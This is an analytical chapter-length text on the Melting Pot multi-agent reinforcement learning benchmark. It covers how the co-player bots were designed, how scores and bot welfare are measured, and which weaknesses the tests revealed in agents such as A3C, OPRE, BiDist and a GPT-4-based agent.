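Designers can use observed behaviour to choose bots as well as to reject them. Agapiou and colleagues did this for *Allelopathic Harvest*, in which sixteen players share 348 berry plants of three colours. An unripe berry ripens at each step with probability $5\times10^{-6}\,b$, where $b$ is the number of plants of its colour. When no berries are ripe yet, about 0.20 berries ripen per step across the map if there are 116 plants of each colour, and about 0.61 if all the plants are the same colour.

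The players can replant berries in another colour, but they disagree about which colour is best. Each player earns 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 point for any other. For a player who prefers red, the berries that ripen each step are worth about 0.27 points in total on the evenly mixed map, 0.61 on an all-green map and 1.21 on an all-red one. Even an all-green map is therefore worth more than twice as much to this player as the mixed one.

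The designers trained a large set of bots and picked those with a relatively strong tendency to plant green. One scenario puts twelve of these bots with four agents under test that prefer red. The four are too few to turn the map red, so they do best by helping the bots plant green. A second scenario uses bots picked for planting red, so the agents don't have to give up the color they prefer.

With selection, the designer doesn't have to invent a reward for each behaviour, but the behaviour has to arise in some training run first. A "relatively strong tendency" means only that a bot planted more green than the others in the set, which may not be much. For the cooking games, Agapiou and colleagues similarly selected bots by skill. They used a bot from the end of its training as a skilled chef and an earlier version of it as a less skilled apprentice.

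### A Clean Up bot from idea to scenario

The conditional cooperator in *Clean Up* is modeled on people who are willing to do a share of the work but not to be the only ones doing it. A puppet network can learn the two behaviors the bot needs, cleaning the river and eating berries, as separate goals. A script then counts how many other players are cleaning and sets the goal to cleaning if at least $c$ of them are, and to eating otherwise. The designer has to choose $c$, and this choice substantially changes the task that the agents under test face.

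In the 2021 version, one scenario places a single bot with $c=1$ among six agents under test. If none of the agents cleans, the bot doesn't either. If one agent cleans, the bot joins it, making two cleaners, which is usually the most efficient number. The agents therefore need to keep at least one of them in the river at all times. They can take turns, which Leibo and colleagues point out would spread the reward more equally, but if one agent leaves before the next arrives, the bot leaves too.

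With $c=2$, the bot waits for two others, so two of the six agents must clean all the time. The bot then joins them as a third cleaner, one more than the game usually needs. Suppose the agents learned in training to go back to the berries whenever they see more than two players in the river. This habit is sensible when they play among themselves, but with the bot, when one agent leaves, the bot sees only one other cleaner and leaves too. The remaining agent cannot clean fast enough to keep many berries growing. The agents do best if they notice how the bot behaves and accept the waste of a third cleaner.

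Another scenario has two bots with $c=2$ and five agents under test. Two agents must clean to get the bots started, but then one of the agents can stop, because each bot still sees two other cleaners, the other bot and the remaining agent. If that last agent also stops, each bot sees only one other cleaner, and both quit. Two agents must then return to the river to restart the bots.

Starting $k$ bots with the same threshold $c$ takes $c$ agents, and keeping them going takes $c-(k-1)$, or none if that number is negative.

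| Bots ($k$) | Other cleaners each bot requires ($c$) | Agents needed to start the bots | Agents needed to keep them going | Total number of cleaners afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In the first scenario, an agent that had learned to always clean would prompt the bots to act by itself, but in the others it would need a companion.

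*Melting Pot 2.0* raises the thresholds to two for the ordinary conditional cooperator and three for the "suspicious" one. It also adds a "nice" version that cleans for at least the first 200 steps, whatever the others do. In one of the new scenarios, two agents under test play with five suspicious bots. According to Agapiou and colleagues, at least three individuals from the population under test must clean at the start, after which the bots will keep one another cleaning. The two agents could never reach that threshold by themselves, so either the description contains an error or the bots sometimes begin cleaning without the required number. Checking whether each bot follows its rule would not reveal this problem, because the fault would lie in the combination of the rule and the number of players.

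### Partners that no algorithm could yet learn to be

The clean-and-eat puppet combines two behaviours that are easy to train. Co-players for *Commons Harvest: Partnership* were harder to make, because Leibo and colleagues wanted to test agents for an ability that no available algorithm could produce.

In the Commons Harvest games, how fast an eaten apple grows back depends on how many apples remain nearby. With three or more, the chance is 0.025 per step, an average wait of 40 steps. With two, the average wait is 200 steps, and with one it is 1,000, the length of an episode. With none, the apple never grows back. A player alone in an orchard would therefore leave some apples uneaten. In a group, however, another player may eat any apple that one player leaves, so self-interested agents learn to eat everything.

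In the version where each room has a single entrance, one player can defend a room, and earlier work had shown that agents learn to zap intruders at the entrance and then harvest sustainably. The Partnership version gives each room two entrances, so one player cannot defend it alone. Two players can share a room, but each must trust the other to guard one entrance and leave enough apples for new ones to grow.

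Leibo and colleagues knew from preliminary work that the best agents of the time had great difficulty learning this kind of trust. To test whether an agent could trust a partner, they needed trustworthy bots, so they placed invisible tiles down the middle of each room and penalised the bots during training for crossing them. For a bot that has learned not to cross, half of the room is much like the older room with a single entrance, where agents reliably learn to guard the door and pick the apples sparingly. Agapiou and colleagues explain that the penalty is absent in the test, but the bots stay on their own side because they are no longer learning. An agent that shares the room therefore sees a partner that reliably guards one door and takes only its fair share of the apples.

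A test for an ability requires a situation in which the ability is useful, but the co-players in that situation may be much simpler than an agent that has the ability. A tennis coach, for example, can test a player's return with a machine that only serves balls. The bots therefore do not need to understand trust in any general way, and Leibo and colleagues do not claim that they do. Designers can prepare a test before anyone knows how to train an agent that passes it, which helps keep the suite difficult as algorithms improve.

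The same trick makes a high score harder to interpret. An agent will do well if it guards one door and harvests its own side sustainably, and the bots do this because of an imaginary wall. Two bots sharing a room would probably hold it and earn a good score in a test of trust. An agent could pass for a similar reason, perhaps because its training happened to give it a preference for one side of the room. To find out whether an agent relies on its partner's conduct, a designer would need to add a scenario in which the partner neglects its door or overeats, and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. *Melting Pot 2.0* partly does this by adding aggressive bots that harvest sustainably but do not trust their partners.

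The method also depended on knowing a simpler game in which agents already learned the right behaviour, and on finding a penalty that would make the hard game resemble it. A trustworthy partner only needs to follow a fixed pattern of guarding and eating. Other social abilities cannot be simplified this way. For example, a partner for a test of bargaining or teaching would have to respond sensibly to offers or mistakes that the designer had not foreseen, and a penalty for crossing a line would not be enough to train one.

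## How is a group of agents scored?

At the end of a test episode, each player has its own return, whether it is an agent under test or a bot. Leibo and colleagues reduce these returns to one number, the focal per-capita return, which is the average return of the agents under test. In a game with $N$ players, let $c_i$ be 1 if an agent under test fills place $i$ and 0 if a bot does, and let $m$ be the number of agents under test. The score is

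$$\bar R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N)\big].$$

Here $R_i$ is player $i$'s expected return when the players use the policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over those policies, since the evaluator picks each agent at random from the focal population and each bot from the background population. Evaluators estimate the score by running many episodes; the final round of the 2023 contest used 80 per scenario for most entries.

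Suppose a seven-player game has three agents under test and four bots. The agents earn 120, 90 and 60, so their score is the average, 90. The bots earn 30, 30, 60 and 0, which doesn't affect the score. The score also doesn't depend on how the agents divide their earnings, since returns of 270, 0 and 0 would still average 90. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in an apple-gathering game where one player can hold a room full of apples. Agents that took turns in the room would share the apples more equally, but their score would not rise.

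An alternative is to add up the rewards of all the players, including the bots. Agapiou and colleagues reject this because they wanted a single measure that would work in every game in the suite, and in a zero-sum game the total is always zero, whoever wins.

### Majorities, minorities and copies

Leibo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company that cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The proportion could change overnight if a competitor recalled its own cars. Melting Pot therefore tests agents in both situations. In resident mode, the agents under test outnumber the bots, and the test is whether the agents keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar bots join them. In visitor mode, the bots outnumber the agents, and the test is often whether an agent can recognise and follow the bots' conventions. Scenarios with equal numbers,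 such as four agents and four bots in one of the chemistry games, belong to neither mode.

Two *Clean Up* scenarios show how different the demands can be. In one, three agents visit four altruistic bots that spend much of their time cleaning the river and rarely eat. The agents should only eat, since cleaning would waste their time. In the other, four resident agents play with three bots that never clean. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that all four agents should clean at the same time, so that berries grow faster than the bots can eat them and some are left when the agents return. Never cleaning is therefore ideal in the first scenario but harmful in the second. An agent that always cleans earns nothing in either, although its companions benefit in the second.

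A habit that is harmless in one agent can be disastrous when many agents share it. Trivedi and colleagues give the example of taking too much from a common resource. In the universalization test, the evaluator draws one policy from the focal population and fills every place in the game with copies of it, leaving no bots. Leibo and colleagues compare this to the moral question of what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. Because the test needs no bots, developers could easily make it part of training, so it does not measure how well agents cope with strangers. Leibo and colleagues include it to help diagnose failures. It is not useful in zero-sum games, because the copies' average score is always zero.

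### Specialists and roles

The universalization test exposes faults such as a fixed division of labour. Suppose seven agents have trained together in *Clean Up*, and two of them always clean while the other five always eat. The team may do very well, but seven copies of a cleaner would never eat a berry, and seven copies of an eater would soon run out of berries. Leibo and colleagues found this pattern in a chemistry game, where agents trained with one algorithm did well together but badly in groups of copies.

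The ordinary scenarios also penalise such a team, though less severely, because the evaluator draws each agent independently. Each draw has a 5/7 chance of producing an eater, so with four places to fill, about 26% of episodes will have no cleaner among the agents drawn. Even with all seven places to fill, only about 32% of episodes will have exactly two cleaners. When Agapiou and colleagues tested their own agents, the same agent could fill several places in one episode, which had never happened in training.

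Leibo and colleagues intended this penalty because they wanted generalist agents that divide the work during the episode, in response to what the others are doing. The winning contest entry, a set of hand-written rules, did this in *Clean Up*. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, its agents first walk to the west wall and line up. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others at the wall become harvesters. Every agent follows the same rules, so it doesn't matter which of them the evaluator draws. The penalty makes less sense for a team that will always work as a complete set, such as the robots in a single warehouse, because independent draws would understate how well it will perform.

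Some games give players different roles. The first version of Melting Pot fully supported only games in which all players could observe and do the same kinds of things. *Melting Pot 2.0* adds roles, which determine what a player can observe and which actions it can take. A role can also determine what a player prefers. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, for example, eight of the sixteen players normally prefer red berries and the other eight prefer green.

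The part of the software that builds a game, which Agapiou and colleagues call a substrate factory, takes a list of roles $\mathbf r=(r_1,\dots,r_N)$, one for each place. Developers can use it freely to train agents for every role the game allows, but they do not know which list of roles a test scenario will use. During the test, the evaluator fills each place from the agents trained for its role, so an agent trained to prefer red berries never has to play as one that prefers green. Roles would not help the team with two fixed cleaners, however, because players in *Clean Up* choose whether to clean and the game does not assign the job to anyone.

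Roles can also make raw returns misleading. On an all-green map, each berry is worth twice as much to a player who prefers green as to one who prefers red. A group of red-preferring agents could therefore play better than a green-preferring group and still have a lower average return.

### Putting different games on one scale

A return of 90 might be excellent in one scenario and poor in another. To make scores easier to compare, Leibo and colleagues convert each return $\bar R$ into a normalised score,

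$$s=\frac{\bar R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}},$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns that any of the agents being compared earned in the same scenario. If the worst return in the invented example is 10 and the best is 210, the three agents' score is $(90-10)/(210-10)=0.4$.

A random agent and an exploiter are meant to mark the bottom and top of the scale. The random agent ignores its observations and chooses every action with equal probability. The exploiter trains in the test scenario, with the same bots, for up to a billion steps. The other agents first encounter those bots in the test, so the exploiter should have a large advantage. If both work as intended, a score of 0.4 means that an agent's performance is 40% of the way from the random agent's to the exploiter's.

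Leibo and colleagues call the scores of the random agent and the exploiter rough estimates of the lowest and highest possible scores. An agent can do worse than random if it has learned to do the wrong thing. The exploiter can only be as good as the algorithm that trained it, so the best possible response to the bots may score far higher.

The 2023 contest used the same formula but fixed both ends of the scale in advance. According to AIcrowd (2023), which hosted the contest, the worst performer among the *Melting Pot 2.0* baselines in each scenario counted as 0 and the best as 1. Entries could score below 0 or above 1, and eight of the 23 teams in the final averaged above 1. AIcrowd averaged the scenario scores within each of the four games and then averaged the four results, so a scenario counted for more if its game had fewer scenarios. Among the public scenarios, *Allelopathic Harvest*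 had three and *Clean Up* had nine, so one scenario in the first game carried as much weight as three in the second.

A scale with no upper limit can also give one scenario too much influence. If the baselines in a scenario earned between 10 and 20, an entry that earned 60 there would score 5, enough to offset poor results in several others. The organisers recalculated the contest ranking after discarding the top and bottom quarters of the episodes, and the order of the teams did not change. Because they trimmed by episode, this check probably protects better against a few extreme episodes than against a scenario with too narrow a scale.

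### When the reference agents fail

Agapiou and colleagues list sixteen scenarios, out of more than 250, in which an exploiter did no better than the random agent. For the five in repeated rock, paper, scissors, they trained a replacement with a different algorithm, and it did well. The other eleven include three in King of the Hill, four in kitchens where the partner never moves, and the *Clean Up* scenario with three bots that never clean.

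An agent can practise on a test for a billion steps and learn nothing useful. Leibo and colleagues offer two explanations. In games such as King of the Hill, the bots are strong from the start, so a beginner struggles to learn how to beat them. Learning is easier in self-play because an agent's opponents improve along with it. In *Clean Up*, each exploiter tries to increase only its own return, so when several of them share a scenario, they fail to cooperate. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share their rewards might give a better upper bound.

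If the exploiter fails, the best of the ordinary agents usually sets the top of the scale and scores 1, even if it has barely learned anything. Suppose the random agent and the exploiter both get a return of 10, while two ordinary agents get 12 and 20. The ordinary agents' normalised scores are 0.2 and 1. If a competent exploiter had got 210, the same two agents would have scored 0.01 and 0.05. Agapiou and colleagues warn that some of their reported scores are too high for this reason. A narrow scale also magnifies the effect of chance, since a two-point difference in return changes the score by 0.2 in the first example.

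The opposite problem arose in scenario 0 of *Collaborative Cooking*, where the random agent did better than any other. The bots in this scenario were competent cooks, and the random agent mostly stayed out of their way, while the trained agents interfered. The random agent therefore scored 1, and the worst of the others scored 0. If the random agent earned 50 and two trained agents earned 30 and 40, the one that earned 40 would score 0.5, which looks like moderate success even though it did worse than the random agent. A high score in this scenario is also weak evidence of cooperation, because an agent could earn one by staying out of the bots' way.

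In Coins, the random agent scored so low that the other agents looked good by comparison. The payoffs explain how this can happen. Suppose 100 coins appear, half in each player's colour, and the agent's partner is the harsh bot that retaliates after a single stolen coin. If the agent takes only its own colour, so does the bot, and the agent earns 50 points. If the agent takes every coin it can, so does the bot. The agent then collects about 50 coins but loses 2 points for each of the roughly 25 coins of its colour that the bot takes, so it ends with about 0 points.

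A random agent collects perhaps 10 coins. Some of them are the bot's colour, which triggers retaliation from the bot. If the bot takes the remaining 90, including 45 of the agent's colour, the agent earns $10-2\times45=-80$. On a scale from −80 to 50, an agent that never cooperates and earns 0 would score 0.62. If no agent in the comparison had learned to cooperate, the top of the scale would be about 0 and the same agent would score close to 1.

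These numbers are invented, but Agapiou and colleagues report the same pattern. Their random agent's return was a large negative number, and the trained agents had high normalised scores. When the researchers watched them play, they found that none of the trained agents had learned to cooperate.

A normalised score is therefore hard to interpret without the raw returns of the random agent and the exploiter. Even when both agents work as intended, the same score in two scenarios may not represent the same level of skill. *Beyond the high score* similarly points out that, in tests generally, a system that scores 30% in one area and 80% in another may not be better at the second, which may just be easier.

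### What happens to the bots

Even with good reference agents, the score would leave out the group's effect on the bots. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this effect may indicate how the agents would affect people. A driving agent that reaches its destination quickly by forcing other cars to brake may have a high return even though it slows the other drivers down.

Coins also has a scenario in which the bot always cooperates, taking only coins of its own colour. With the same 100 coins, an agent that cooperated too would earn 50, as would the bot. If the agent instead took all 50 coins of its own colour and half of the bot's, it would earn 75. The bot would collect its remaining 25 coins but lose 50 points for the stolen ones, leaving it with −25, which is 75 points fewer than if the agent had cooperated. Agapiou and colleagues confirm that ignoring the colours maximises the score in this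 scenario, so a perfect score means the agent has thoroughly exploited its partner.

In other scenarios, the agents' own returns are a poor measure of how they treat the bots. In *Boat Race*, pairs of players row across a river to reach apples. When both players paddle together, the boat moves one place every three steps. A player can also flail, which gives the boat a 10% chance of moving at each step and makes a partner who is paddling lose 0.5 points. Agapiou and colleagues consider flailing beside a bot that always paddles to be only slightly worse for the agent than paddling, but it causes large losses for the bot. The bot's return would therefore distinguish a considerate agent from an inconsiderate one far more clearly than the agent's own return.

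Leibo and colleagues therefore propose the bots' average return as a secondary measure. In the seven-player example, it is 30. This number should be compared with another, such as the average return of the same bots with other agents in the same scenario, because a low return can result from how the bots themselves behave. The altruistic bots in *Clean Up* will always have low returns because they rarely eat, and some bots lower their own return to punish a partner.

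An average can also hide a bot that gets nothing, so Leibo and colleagues measure how equally the bots' income is distributed. They use one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone earns the same. For $n$ bots with returns $r_1,\dots,r_n$, income equality is

$$Q=1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|r_i^+-r_j^+|}{2n\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i^+},$$

where $r_i^+$ is $r_i$ if the return is positive and 0 otherwise. With returns of 30, 30, 60 and 0, the differences between the six pairs of bots are 0, 30, 30, 30, 30 and 60, which add up to 180. The formula counts each pair twice, giving 360. The denominator is $2\times4\times120=960$, so $Q=1-360/960=0.625$.

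Leibo and colleagues state that $Q$ is 0 when only one bot has a positive return, but their formula gives $1/n$. If one bot earns $r$ and the others earn nothing, the differences add up to $2(n-1)r$ and the denominator is $2nr$, so $Q=1-(n-1)/n=1/n$. With four bots, the lowest possible value is 0.25, so 0.625 is halfway between the minimum and perfect equality. With two bots, the lowest value is 0.5, and with a single bot $Q$ is always 1 if it earns anything. Values from scenarios with different numbers of bots are therefore not directly comparable. With at least two bots, rescaling $Q$ to $(nQ-1)/(n-1)$ would give a range of 0 to 1.

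The equality measure also treats any loss as zero, so a bot that loses 25 points counts the same as one that breaks even. If no bot has a positive return, the formula divides zero by zero and is undefined. Because $Q$ measures only how income is shared, four bots that earn 1 point each have perfect equality, so $Q$ needs to be read together with the average return. Leibo and colleagues found that in one game, based on Chicken, where the worst outcome is for both players to defect, agents trained to share their rewards greatly increased the bots' average return but made their incomes slightly less equal. This is probably because not every bot could find one of these agents to partner with or exploit.

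The contest organisers could have combined the results for agents and bots in several ways. Trivedi and colleagues define social welfare as the sum of all the players' returns, which is 390 in the seven-player example. They also mention Rawlsian welfare, which depends on the worst-off player, and Nash welfare, which multiplies the returns together. Both would be 0 in the example because one bot earned nothing. But the contest ranked teams only by the returns of their own agents. After seeing high-ranking entries do well while the bots did badly, Trivedi and colleagues concluded that several measures of welfare would have been better.

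Leibo and colleagues calculated the bots' average return and equality only for scenarios where agents were not the majority, so that each scenario would include enough bots. This excluded resident mode, in which a few unfamiliar bots join an established majority of agents and may be especially easy to exploit. Equality means little with only one or two bots, but their average return could still have been measured over more episodes.

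## Which weaknesses have these tests shown?

The first agents tested on Melting Pot were trained with three learning algorithms. A3C is a standard method in which a network learns a policy together with an estimate of future reward. V-MPO was newer and had done very well on single-agent problems. OPRE was designed for several agents. Its policy first chooses an option meant as a response to what the co-players are doing, then picks actions to carry it out. With each algorithm, Leibo and colleagues trained ordinary, selfish agents, which learned to raise their own return, and "prosocial" agents, which shared their rewards during training and so learned to raise the group's average return.

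Each algorithm had only one training run in each of 21 games, so some of the differences in scores may be due to luck. Each run trained as many agents as the game has players, for a billion steps each, and the tests drew players from that group. A low score shows only that something went wrong, and finding the cause usually requires comparing scenarios.

### Cooperators among strangers

In Stag Hunt, group-rewarded agents did about as well in training as selfish ones, or better, but they did much worse with bots. The returns for OPRE show the pattern:

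| Co-players | Selfish OPRE | Group-rewarded OPRE | Random agent | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents it trained with | 29.5 | 41.6 | 1.2 | – |
| Seven stag hunters | 34.1 | 16.4 | 2.7 | 65.9 |
| Seven hare hunters | 26.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 54.4 |
| Six grim reciprocators | 40.4 | 27.7 | 4.0 | 53.8 |

Leibo and colleagues attribute the drop to the agents' experience. Group-rewarded agents learned only to cooperate, so they had no practice with partners who defect. The result with hare hunters fits this explanation. Hunting stag among them earns nothing, and group-rewarded OPRE earned barely more than the random agent.

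The result with stag hunters is harder to explain this way. Cooperating is the best policy there, but the group-rewarded variants of all three algorithms earned less than the selfish ones. For OPRE, part of the reason is that the group-rewarded variant had fewer meetings. If the bots carry mostly stag tokens, each meeting earns an agent between 2 and 4 points, whatever tokens the agent carries. Group-rewarded OPRE earned 16.4 points, so it averaged at most 8.2 meetings per episode. Selfish OPRE earned 34.1, so it averaged at least 8.5.

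The group-rewarded agent therefore met other players less often, which a lack of practice with defectors does not explain. It may have learned to leave meetings to others because it shared in their rewards anyway. Leibo and colleagues mention such "lazy agents" as a general problem with group rewards, but not as a cause of this result. Recording each agent's meetings and tokens would show how much of the drop came from too few meetings and how much from choosing the wrong prey.

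Bach or Stravinsky is a game in which two players want to make the same choice, but each prefers a different one. Selfish and group-rewarded OPRE earned almost the same in training (10.4 and 10.6), but in one scenario the selfish version earned 8.9 and the group-rewarded version 1.6. Leibo and colleagues give the same explanation as for Stag Hunt. However, selfish V-MPO earned only 1.9 in that scenario, so an agent can fail there even if it was never trained with a group reward. In the other scenario, none of the six kinds of agent earned more than 2.3, while the exploiter earned 6.5.

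The apple-gathering game *Commons Harvest: Open* gives clearer evidence that uncooperative co-players are the problem. Because selfish agents stripped the trees, they earned about 16 points each in training, much less than the 30 that random agents earned. Group-rewarded agents held back and earned between 51 and 66. When two greedy bots joined them, they earned between 16 and 25, still at least as much as selfish agents in the same scenario. With six greedy bots, the group-rewarded agents earned between 5 and 14, while the selfish agents still earned about 16.

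The game and the agents are the same in all three cases, and the benefit of restraint shrinks as the number of greedy players grows. This is good evidence that the greedy players caused the drop. It does not show how, since they could have eaten the apples the agents left or zapped the agents off the map.

### Public work and fixed roles

In *Clean Up*, where berries grow only if somebody cleans the river, selfish agents earned nothing in training with any of the three algorithms tested. Group-rewarded agents earned 37 points with A3C, 73 with OPRE and 189 with V-MPO. Leibo and colleagues conclude that only group-rewarded agents learned policies significantly better than random.

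This is true of the training results but not of every scenario. When four altruistic bots cleaned the river, selfish OPRE earned 331 and group-rewarded OPRE earned 291. In another scenario, selfish OPRE earned 134 and the random agent earned 42. Selfish OPRE could evidently eat berries when others had cleaned the river. With the altruistic bots, selfish A3C earned only 92, while group-rewarded A3C earned 380. Selfish A3C may have been bad at finding and eating berries, since few ever grew on the map during its training.

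The scenarios distinguish two faults that both produce a return of zero in training. An agent that does well with altruistic bots but gets no reward with bots that never clean has failed to learn cleaning. An agent that does badly even with altruistic bots has probably failed to learn harvesting too.

Group-rewarded agents had a different weakness in this game. The V-MPO team that earned 189 points per player in training earned only 13.5 in the universalization test, where every player is a copy of the same agent. This was probably because some members of the team had specialized in cleaning and others in eating.

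The drop was even sharper in *Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles*, the game in which Leibo and colleagues found such specialists. Selfish OPRE earned 238 in training and between 139 and 178 in the four scenarios with bots, but its copies earned only 1.5. Copies of the A3C and V-MPO agents did almost as badly. The drop was much smaller in the other chemistry game, where V-MPO earned 178 in training and its copies earned 138.

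The universalization test comes closer to identifying a cause than most of the scenarios do, because it changes only the mix of agents and adds no unfamiliar ones. But copies of an agent could fail even without specialization, because they all head for the same molecule at once and block each other. An evaluator could check by filling half the places with copies of one agent and half with copies of another. If some pairs recover most of the training score, the agents are specialists that need each other. If no pair does, the team may need more than two roles, or the copies may be blocking each other.

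### Agents that never learned the game

A test with strangers can reveal overfitting only in agents that do well with familiar partners. None of the agents earned anything in training in the two cooking games, so their test results there are weak evidence of how they cope with strangers. Some of their test returns still look high. In one scenario, A3C earned 252, but the random agent earned 248, so the scenario's bots must have done nearly all the cooking.

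In purely competitive games, the training score can't be used to detect weaknesses, because the players' returns always average zero. In the eight-player version of rock, paper, scissors, the exploiters earned about 0.6 against bots that favoured a single choice, while no trained agent earned more than 0.09. Leibo and colleagues could not tell from the returns alone whether the agents had not learned to notice what their opponents were collecting or had not learned to act on it.

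### A different ranking in 2022

In the 2021 results, V-MPO had the highest average score, followed by OPRE and then A3C. Agapiou and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with more than twice as many games and three training runs in each. A3C, which they had renamed ACB, moved from last place to first.

Their main hypothesis concerns PopArt, a part of the network that adjusts for the size of the rewards. Returns in Melting Pot range from about 4 in a simple coordination game to several hundred in *Clean Up*. If a network corrects its estimates in proportion to its errors, it will make far larger changes in *Clean Up*, and settings that suit one game may be too cautious or too unstable for the other. PopArt keeps track of the average return $\mu$ and its typical spread $\sigma$, and the network learns from

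$$\tilde G=\frac{G-\mu}{\sigma}$$

instead of the raw return $G$. A return of 300 in a game where $\mu=200$ and $\sigma=100$ then counts the same as a return of 3 where $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=1$. In 2021, only V-MPO had this component. In 2022, all three algorithms had it.

PopArt does not depend on co-players and could help just as much in a single-player game. If the hypothesis is correct, V-MPO's lead in 2021 owed more to how it rescaled its learning targets than to any skill in dealing with unfamiliar co-players. Agapiou and colleagues had also moved the training to different hardware, retuned the algorithms and added many scenarios, and any of these changes may have contributed. Isolating PopArt's effect would require training A3C with and without it while keeping everything else the same.

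OPRE's last place has several possible explanations too. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that the new scenarios may be harder for it, or that it gained less from PopArt. They also gave OPRE only an average of its co-players' observations during training, which probably hides differences between individuals when there are many co-players. They warn against taking any of the results as a definitive verdict on the algorithms.

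The 2022 results also weaken one of the 2021 findings. As in 2021, group-rewarded agents did worse than selfish ones overall and were the only agents to do significantly better than random in *Clean Up*. But they were now the best agents in *Stag Hunt*, which had been one of the main examples of their failure. They still trained only with other group-rewarded agents, so that kind of training does not always make agents do badly with unfamiliar partners. The new result may come from better learning or from the new scenarios.

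An independent comparison shows how much a ranking can depend on the choice of games. Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar (2023) published their own versions of OPRE and the actor-critic baseline in *marl-jax*. OPRE did better in all five scenarios of a rock, paper, scissors game, and the baseline did better in all ten scenarios of a Prisoner's Dilemma game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, the baseline had earned 107 in training, compared with 38 for OPRE, so its lead in the tests may reflect how well it had learned the game rather than how well it adapts to new partners.

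Even within one game, an average can hide most of what the tests found. Mehta and colleagues report that two algorithms earned returns of 66 and 68 in training on a game called *Daycare*. Both then earned more than 100 in two test scenarios and less than 1 in the other two, so an algorithm's average over the four would not represent its return in any of them.

### Training with more varied co-players

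If agents fail because their training partners were too similar, more varied partners should help. One common method is to train agents alongside stored earlier versions of themselves. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bidirectional Distillation* that this is not enough, because old versions show only behaviour that the agents have already produced. In Chicken, for example, a group of agents that has learned to yield may never meet a player that refuses to.

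Their method, BiDist, replaces some of the agents with stand-ins during training. In a technique called distillation, one network learns to imitate another. The stand-ins' policies $\pi_{\phi_i}$ and the agents' policies $\pi_{\theta_i}$ differ by

$$\mathcal L(\phi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb E_{o_i}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_i}(\cdot\mid o_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\phi_i}(\cdot\mid o_i)\big)\Big],$$

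where $o_i$ is an observation and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. BiDist alternates between two kinds of update. One lowers $\mathcal L$, so that the stand-ins imitate the agents and then lag behind as the agents keep learning. The other raises $\mathcal L$, so that the stand-ins come to prefer actions that the agents would avoid.

With eight possible actions, raising $\mathcal L$ can push the probability of the agents' most common action below 0.125 and make another action the most common. Adding randomness would not do this, because even a completely random stand-in chooses each action with probability 0.125. BiDist changes the stand-in in very small steps, because one that differs too much may stop playing the game sensibly.

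Feng and colleagues compared BiDist with five other methods on 25 test scenarios from five Melting Pot games. BiDist had the highest return in 22 and came close in the other three. The published scores are scaled so that the worst of the six methods gets 0 and the best gets 1, so a score of 1 may still be a poor result. In Coins, for example, where none of Agapiou and colleagues' agents had learned to cooperate, a score of 1 does not show whether BiDist's agents did.

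The two methods that used old versions of agents as co-players beat MAPPO, a standard algorithm without such partners, in most of the *Pure Coordination* scenarios. But in *Coop Mining*, where players can mine iron alone or more valuable gold together, both did worse than MAPPO in four of the five scenarios. More varied partners therefore do not help in every game, and the kind of variety seems to matter.

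Feng and colleagues also tested what each part of BiDist contributes. When they removed the updates that make the stand-ins differ from the agents, the return in *Pure Coordination* fell to about the level of the better method that uses old versions. This is stronger evidence about the cause of a weakness than a low score is, because they changed the training partners and kept the rest of the algorithm the same. But it comes from a single game, and results may differ in others.

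### Working out what a partner is doing

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, tried to solve the problem without training on the game at all. Their agent uses the language model GPT-4 to write down guesses about another player's strategy, such as "always plays rock". It then uses each guess to predict what the player will do next. A guess starts with a value $V$ of 0, and after each prediction the agent updates it by

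$$V\leftarrow V+0.3\,(r-V),$$

where $r$ is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. Four correct predictions in a row raise $V$ to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. This last value is above the threshold of 0.7, so the agent accepts the guess and plans around it. A single wrong prediction would then lower the value to 0.23, and the agent would start looking for a better guess. This lets it keep up with partners that change strategy during an episode.

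Cross and colleagues tested the agent on 30 Melting Pot scenarios in four games. In two-player rock, paper, scissors, it beat every other method in all nine scenarios, while OPRE's returns stayed near zero. The agent earned consistently positive returns even against a bot that always plays the move that would have beaten the agent's previous one. In the eight-player version, where it has to track seven opponents, it did best in six of eight scenarios.

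The record of guesses helps explain why an agent does badly. In the two-player game, the agent's rewards were near zero or negative while it was still collecting evidence and rose sharply once it had a guess that worked. Performance fell when the researchers removed the steps that test and improve the guesses. The main difficulty in this game therefore seems to be working out the opponent's strategy.

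In the Prisoner's Dilemma, OPRE had the highest returns overall, and the language-model agent was best in only five of the ten scenarios. The agent showed a different weakness here. It often guessed its partner's strategy correctly but wasted time walking across the map for tokens when others were closer. Someone looking only at its returns could have concluded that it did not understand its partners. Many of the bots in this game also reward simple habits, so an agent can do well without recognising the bot's strategy.

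In the cooking game, an agent trained by self-play did moderately well with a skilled partner and very badly with one that did not help. Cross and colleagues attribute this to self-play, which taught the agent one half of a division of labour. Language-model agents did better with the unhelpful partner, a situation in which success requires one cook to repeat a simple sequence of steps.

The comparison between language-model agents and trained agents is not entirely fair. Cross and colleagues gave the language model the rules of the game and a text description of the map, and a hand-written program handled its movement, while OPRE had to learn everything from coloured pixels. The results show that a complete system can do well with strangers, but not how much of its advantage comes from reasoning about them. Each result also rests on only five episodes, some of which cost more than 10 dollars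 in model fees. GPT-4 did far better than the two other language models tested, so newer models may well get different results.

### Melting Pot games without Melting Pot tests

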